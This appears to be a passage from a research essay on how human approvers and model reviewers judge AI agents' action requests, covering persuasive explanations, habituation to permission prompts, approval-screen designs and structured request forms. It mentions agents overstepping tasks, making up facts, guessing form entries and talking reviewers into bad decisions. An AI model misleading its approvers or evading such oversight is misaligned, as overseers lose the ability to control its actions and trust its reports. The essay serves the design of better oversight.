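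The headline experiment gives some further evidence that people notice bad logic. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by about a third of a point less when their reasons did not support their conclusion. The effect of bad logic wasn't reliable for true headlines.

So poor reasoning can partly replace clumsy prose as a warning sign for readers. But even the contradictory explanations convinced people most of the time. Wen and colleagues' experiments also showed that training a model to win approval can make its arguments more consistent without making its answers more accurate, which would remove this warning too.

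In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people used an AI system to assess claims and followed its advice much more often when it was right. Some reported finding errors by comparing its explanations with other evidence. The type of explanation didn't affect participants' confidence or trust.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommended two-sided explanations as the remedy, but people who saw them were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw the reasoning trace (d′ of 0.54 and 0.57, respectively). The people who saw both sides were just less willing to accept answers.

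Accepting requests less readily can still be worthwhile. Suppose an approver gets 80 sound requests and 20 unsound ones and accepts them at the rates in the first table. Replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would prevent about 2 bad approvals and cause about 5 more wrong refusals. The change would be worthwhile if a bad approval did more than about 2.3 times the harm of a wrong refusal. That seems likely for deleting a database, which may be impossible to undo, and unlikely for restarting a test server.

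The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, with up to 250 words for each side, so some of their effect may have come from the extra material or reading time.

The quality of the objections matters too, since a model can always invent some. In an example from Palod and colleagues, R1 correctly solved a calculus problem. The arguments against its answer were that someone might get a sign wrong or forget to halve the result, but they pointed to no mistake in the answer. A reader who notices that the objections are empty has some reason to trust the answer, but one who doesn't may reject it. An agent that must argue against its own request could likewise write that the finance department might still use copy 2, without having checked.

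Two-sided explanations may also be worse for experts. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem at once, they judged R1's answer correctly 80 percent of the time with no explanation and 61.5 percent of the time with a two-sided one. When they thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time, they were right 47.4 percent of the time with no explanation and 64 percent with a two-sided one. Participants were deliberately recruited from people who would know few of the answers, so the first comparison involves few judgements and the difference may well be due to chance.

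### Whether people respond to smooth prose or to the number of claims

Machine-written explanations contain a lot of claims, and their number alone may persuade readers who can't check them, largely regardless of how polished the writing is.

The best evidence for this account is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave models eight strategies for changing people's political opinions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from persuasion research, such as reframing an argument to fit a person's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

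Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the models, instructions and training methods, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own post-training.

Falsehoods didn't seem to be more persuasive than truths. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, which increased the share of inaccurate claims but didn't make the model more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't increase persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. The models seem to have become less accurate as a side effect of making more claims.

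Some of the other experiments fit this account. Marusich and colleagues kept the three styles of explanation similar in length and reading level, and the more persuasive styles didn't increase reliance compared with the neutral one. The most extreme style described a woman as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph", which readers may have found ridiculous. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length fits too, since longer explanations usually contain more claims.

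Other results don't fit as well. R1's reasoning traces could be several times as long as the one-sided explanations. Yet people accepted almost the same share of right answers with each, and slightly fewer wrong answers with the traces. In the headline experiment, longer deceptive explanations were less effective at making people doubt true headlines, and length made no difference for false ones. In the last of the GPT-4o message experiments, readers found the machine-written messages more truthful even when the human messages made the same arguments.

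The political experiments can't show that polish is unimportant, because almost all the models wrote grammatical, orderly prose. Differences in polish could therefore explain little of the variation in persuasion, even if persuasion depends on polish. The experiments also measured changes in opinion on questions that often have no correct answer, so they can't show whether extra claims make people worse at recognising wrong answers.

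The two explanations suggest different remedies. If polish misleads approvers, a company could show requests in a plain standard form. If the number of claims misleads them, a form with room for ten reasons would help little, because an agent can easily fill it. Limiting each request to two or three claims, each with a link to the evidence, would at least give the approver less to check.

### The missing test of polish

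None of these experiments varied only the polish of an explanation and measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Supporting the fourth premise requires such a test, because people may instead respond to an explanation's facts, its length, or the presence of any reason at all.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Danry and colleagues examined whether the Flesch Reading Ease of deceptive explanations predicted changes in belief. Explanations that were easier to read were slightly better at making people doubt true headlines, but not at making them believe false ones, and the first effect was only borderline statistically significant. The researchers also counted grammatical errors, but the analysis they describe covers only length and reading ease. The explanations differed in what they claimed, so readability may not have caused the one positive result.

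Some of the research on raters has similar gaps. Wu and Aji added bad grammar to correct answers but not to wrong ones, so their results can't show whether bad grammar helps people spot errors. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive text than in other text, which is probably the best evidence that an assured tone makes errors harder to spot. But the models wrote new text for each tone, so the claims differed as well as the tone.

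A better experiment would start with justifications that people had written for both sound and unsound proposals. Some readers would see the originals, and others would see versions in which an editor had corrected the grammar and order but kept every claim and hedge. If d′ were lower for the edited versions, the clumsy prose had been helping readers tell sound proposals from unsound ones. If only c were lower, the editing would have made readers more willing to approve proposals without making them worse at judging them. If d′ were higher, the editing would have made the reasoning easier to assess, which is quite possible, since readers have to understand an argument before they can find its flaw.

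Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the one with exam problems. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in d′, each version would need about 1,250 judgements of sound proposals and 1,250 of unsound ones. If each reader judged eight proposals, that would take more than 300 people per version, compared with the 25 in each of Palod and colleagues' groups.

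## Approving an agent's proposed actions

In the experiments on exam problems and factual questions, people judged answers that were already right or wrong, but an approver judges an action that hasn't happened yet. A mistaken approval may not be discovered for months, and if the approver refuses to let the agent delete the three database copies, nobody may ever find out whether deleting them would have been safe. Approvers therefore learn little from their decisions, especially their refusals.

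Approvers also depend on the agent for information, since it often writes the only description they see. When it doesn't, they may see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

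### Prompts for single commands

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. But they rejected 39 percent of plans, in which the agent sets out a whole piece of work before starting it.

Approving 97 percent of prompts doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. If 3 percent were unsafe, a perfect approver would also approve 97 percent. A better test is whether people notice a plainly dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and in each session replaced the text of one prompt with such a command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

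Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the fall could mean that they got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or only that they became more willing to approve any command. If they accepted 97 percent of safe commands throughout, their ability to tell the two apart (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If that rate rose from 97 to 99.5 percent, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and only their bias toward accepting changed, though in both cases they approved most of the dangerous commands.

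The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was promoting a feature that hands most approvals to a model. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that more motivated users could do several times better and still miss many dangerous commands.

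These prompts showed commands rather than polished arguments, so the testers' failure looks like inattention. Losing clumsy prose as a cue can matter only where people read the prose, because clumsier writing wouldn't have warned someone who was pressing Enter without reading.

People do much better when they review a few requests written in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. People who decided on each action individually, spending about eight seconds on each, allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6 percent of the other actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

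These people made 18 decisions, and more than a third called for a refusal, so they had little chance to fall into a habit of approving. Some of the actions they wrongly allowed were also fairly harmless. Eighty-eight percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 percent let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan also tested a way to reduce the number of prompts. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, some participants set a rule in advance that the assistant could always do it, could never do it, or had to ask first. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unnecessary actions these participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, and then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions the assistant asked about. Perhaps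 setting rules made them feel they had already taken precautions.

### Habit or earned trust

People who review real work also seem to become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code that someone else reviews before they take effect. The reviews came from 400 people over seven months of 2025, and each person had reviewed at least ten of these requests. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. People's latest reviews had 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code than their earliest.

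In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of the agents' requests rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports rising approval of agents' pull requests, with no clear trend for human ones, and finds that the effect of experience remains after allowing for the date and size of the pull request.

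Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. That inference is shaky because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to question, so better code would also attract fewer comments, and the agents' developers updated them during those months. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Interviews can't easily settle the question either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

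### How carefully people read plans

Smooth prose is most likely to mislead users when they review plans, because plans are longer than commands and users reject them often enough to suggest that they read them. But a rejection may only be a request for changes, and the 39 percent figure doesn't show whether users reject the right plans.

Even plans often get only a quick look. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, of whom six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. This approach is sensible when there is something to inspect afterwards, but it doesn't work for a deletion, which leaves nothing to check.

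People who do consider a plan may still miss its flaws. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent's initial plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the three riskier ones. A score for how well people's trust matched the quality of the plan ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans, but from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones. If these scores are the shares of people whose trust was appropriate, people who could not change the plans trusted about 87 percent of both the sound and the flawed ones, and their d′ would be about zero.

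Some of the flaws were hard to spot. In one plan, the agent put two actions into a single step and then carried out only one of them. A reader who didn't know the agent worked this way had little reason to object. Editing by users raised this plan's average quality slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 out of 5, but made the three sound plans worse.

This experiment included no clumsily written plans, so it can't show that polish caused the misplaced trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people's trust tended to rise when a model refined its plan, but their accuracy in evaluating the plan did not. This is slightly better evidence for an effect of polish, but refinement can change a plan's steps as well as its wording.

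### Giving approvers the facts

A remedy can help approvers tell sound requests from unsound ones, or it can just make them refuse more of both. Several obvious remedies do little to help people tell the difference. Two-sided explanations mainly made people less willing to accept answers, general warnings barely reduced the truth effect, and hard-to-read fonts didn't help people reason.

An experiment on what an approval screen should show offers more promising evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built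 the file from the full invoice data.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which makes 960 decisions. They used one of four screens:

- a short description of the action;
- the description with the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient;
- those details with the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time;
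- the same facts as the log screen, arranged around the consequence of the action.

In the invoice example, the approver would read on the last screen that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The screen would highlight the log entries that supported this, but leave the approver to decide whether sending the attachment would break the user's instructions. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the published approval rates.

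| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s |

Between the first screen and the last, people became more reluctant to approve requests and probably better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones. The change in reluctance (c) is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The rise of 0.5 in discrimination (d′) is only about 1.9 standard errors, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person made 12 decisions. Still, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points and approvals of safe ones by only 6, which is the effect a useful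 substitute for the lost cue should have.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts rather than arranging them. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the plain log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement gave no advantage when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

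Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers expected trouble or soon learned to. If only 10 in every 1,000 were unsafe and people approved at the same rates, moving from the short description to the last screen would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests, but it would cause about 58 more wrong refusals and add nearly five hours of reading. Even ignoring the reading time, the change would be worthwhile only if an unsafe approval did more than about 19 times the harm of a wrong refusal. Deleting a database that someone needs could easily do that much harm, but few of an agent's daily commands could. With so few unsafe requests, approvers would probably stop reading the last screen too.

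### Replacing prose with a structure

A company could also require agents to fill in a form instead of writing persuasive paragraphs. This removes differences in prose, but also anything useful the prose might have conveyed, so the form has to help approvers find mistakes in some other way.

Structure can help people find mistakes in the reasoning they are shown. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to school maths problems. Some students read the reasoning as ordinary text, while others saw it in an interactive format, either as highlighted steps, lines resembling a computer program or a diagram. Students judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and between 80.6 and 85.6 percent with the interactive formats.

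These accuracy figures can't separate the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones from a general readiness to reject, because nine in ten solutions were wrong and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent. But the students also had to identify the faulty step, which is much harder to do by rejecting everything. They managed this 66.1 percent of the time with text and 85.2 percent with the diagram. The interactive formats had other advantages, such as a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity, so the improvement didn't necessarily come from removing prose. Every error was also somewhere in the working, whereas a person approving an agent's action can't learn from a form that the finance department uses copy 2 if nobody has put that fact in it.

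Felder and colleagues built a structured format for agents' plans and compared it with the ordinary planning modes of two coding agents. In the structured format, the agent had to state the plan's scope, what it had and hadn't been able to inspect, its assumptions, the alternatives it had rejected and how to check the result. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in the structured format and one in the ordinary format.

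The structured plans led developers to make more requests for tests or other evidence (20, compared with 6 for the ordinary plans) and fewer about presentation (7, compared with 12). Developers also spent longer reviewing and revising the structured plans, an average of 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2, including the time the agent took to make changes.

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a structured plan (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), and 15 of the 16 said the format helped them better understand what the agent would do. Yet their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not reliably differ. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Alternatively, a tidy format may reassure people in the same way as tidy prose. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features.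 Because there were no clearly bad plans to catch, the experiment can't show whether the developers' extra willingness was justified.

### Stating confidence and showing evidence

A form can also state how sure the agent is of its claims. In their review of earlier work, Kim and colleagues note that some ways of communicating a model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others don't. The wording has to match how likely the model is to be right, and models' own wording doesn't reliably do that.

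A single expression of confidence also works poorly for a request that makes several claims. An agent that writes "I am fairly confident that these copies are unused" may be certain about the access log and guessing about everything else. Felder and colleagues warn that "polished plans can hide uncertainty about their premises". One practitioner they interviewed had received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner pointed out that some restrictions are unwritten and known only to a colleague.

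Their format therefore requires the agent to say, for each assumption, whether it found the evidence in the code, took the claim from a named outside source, intends to test it later or has no support for it. This is more useful to an approver than "probably" because it shows what to check. The developers felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions with this format, though the experiment didn't test these labels separately from the rest of the format. An agent can also mislabel a claim, for instance by misreading a log and reporting it as evidence.

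Links let an approver catch such mistakes. They helped in the experiment with the invented AI system Theta, although most participants never clicked on one. Kim and colleagues cite another study, in which users of an AI search tool rarely followed its links. They also cite an evaluation of such tools, which often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

Showing the evidence in the request itself would be safer. An approver is more likely to glance at three lines of an access log than to open the log and search for them. The approval system should copy those lines so that the agent cannot misquote them. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues' screens take the action and its history from a separate record instead of from the agent's account.

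### The database request as a form

The request to delete the three database copies could then look like this. The engineer's instruction and the answer about restoring the copies are new details invented for the example.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Permanently delete copies 1, 2 and 3 of the orders database | Command recorded by the approval system |
| Instruction it serves | "Free some disk space. Don't delete anything we still need." | The engineer's own words |
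| Can anyone undo it? | No | Check by the approval system |
| Disk use now | 91 percent | Disk monitor |
| Reads in the past 30 days | None | Access log, with the relevant lines shown |
| Origin of the copies | A migration that has finished | Migration record, one click away |
| Purpose of the copies now | Not established | The agent found no record |
| Not checked | Whether finance needs copy 2; whether any copy is for emergencies | The agent's statement |
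| Reversible alternative | Take the copies offline for a month | The agent's suggestion |

The clumsy request and the polished one would both produce this form. Neither request mentioned that the purpose of the copies was unknown, which is what the approver most needs to know. The entry on whether anyone can undo the action follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?*, because the same type of command can be trivial in one place and disastrous in another.

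The form helps an approver tell sound requests from unsound ones only if the two tend to produce different entries. Suppose the purpose is "not established" in 60 percent of unsound requests and 15 percent of sound ones. Out of 80 sound and 20 unsound requests, 12 of each would have that entry. An approver who followed up those 24 requests would find 12 of the 20 unsound ones, the same number the reader in the earlier example found by checking 28 clumsily written proposals. These numbers are also invented, but the entry is directly related to whether the deletion is safe, while bad grammar is at most indirectly related.

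The agent could make the approval form less useful by guessing at its answers. If it always wrote "surplus copies from the migration" in the purpose field, the approver would learn nothing from that field. Developers would make such guessing more likely if they trained the agent on approvals. The safest fields are ones the approval system can fill in or check without the agent. The other fields should require a source, such as the name of someone in finance whom the approver can call.

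People also tend to skim long forms. If an agent submitted this table for every command, its approver would soon go back to pressing Enter without reading it carefully, so a company would do better to use it only for irreversible actions.

### Letting another model review the request

A company might have one model review another's requests, since models don't get tired after 50 prompts. But explanations can sway models too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. Each model judged the same answers with and without an explanation that supported them.

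| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| With a plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| With a deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations lowered the model judges' rejection rate by about 13 percentage points for wrong answers and about 11 for right answers. The judges' response criterion (c) fell by about 0.4 on average, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Explanations thus made the models more likely to accept an answer, as they did with people who used Theta.

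The persuasive arguments worked no better than plain explanations, so rhetoric doesn't seem to have been the cause. Generic explanations with nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly more inclined to reject answers. The judges seem to have been swayed by reasons that fitted the particular answer, whether or not the image supported those reasons.

The effect varied a lot between models. It was largest in the eight fairly small open models, at about 20 points. Four of the six commercial models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer wrong answers, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. Cai and colleagues also told the judges to be cautious, which raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point. A company would therefore have to test the model it meant to use. The questions were about images, and reviewing commands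 may be easier or harder for a model.

A reviewing model doesn't have to see the agent's prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The developers removed the agent's own messages so that it couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed the results of its commands mainly because they might contain hostile instructions. When they put both back, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had gone too far. This is some evidence that an agent's account of itself can do more harm than good, although the restored command results may also have contributed.

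That reviewer missed 17 percent of the 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary commands. In most of the misses the developers examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In the later study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. For routine commands, then, a model that ignores the agent's arguments seems to review better than a person who has stopped reading.

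Removing the prose can also remove facts that the reviewer needs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that asks to cancel a particular job. Without the results of earlier commands, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Similarly, it couldn't tell from the delete command what the three database copies are for.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A model could handle routine commands and leave only deletions and other irreversible actions to the approver. But the testers caught just 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Sending approvers fewer requests probably won't be enough unless those requests also show what the company could lose.
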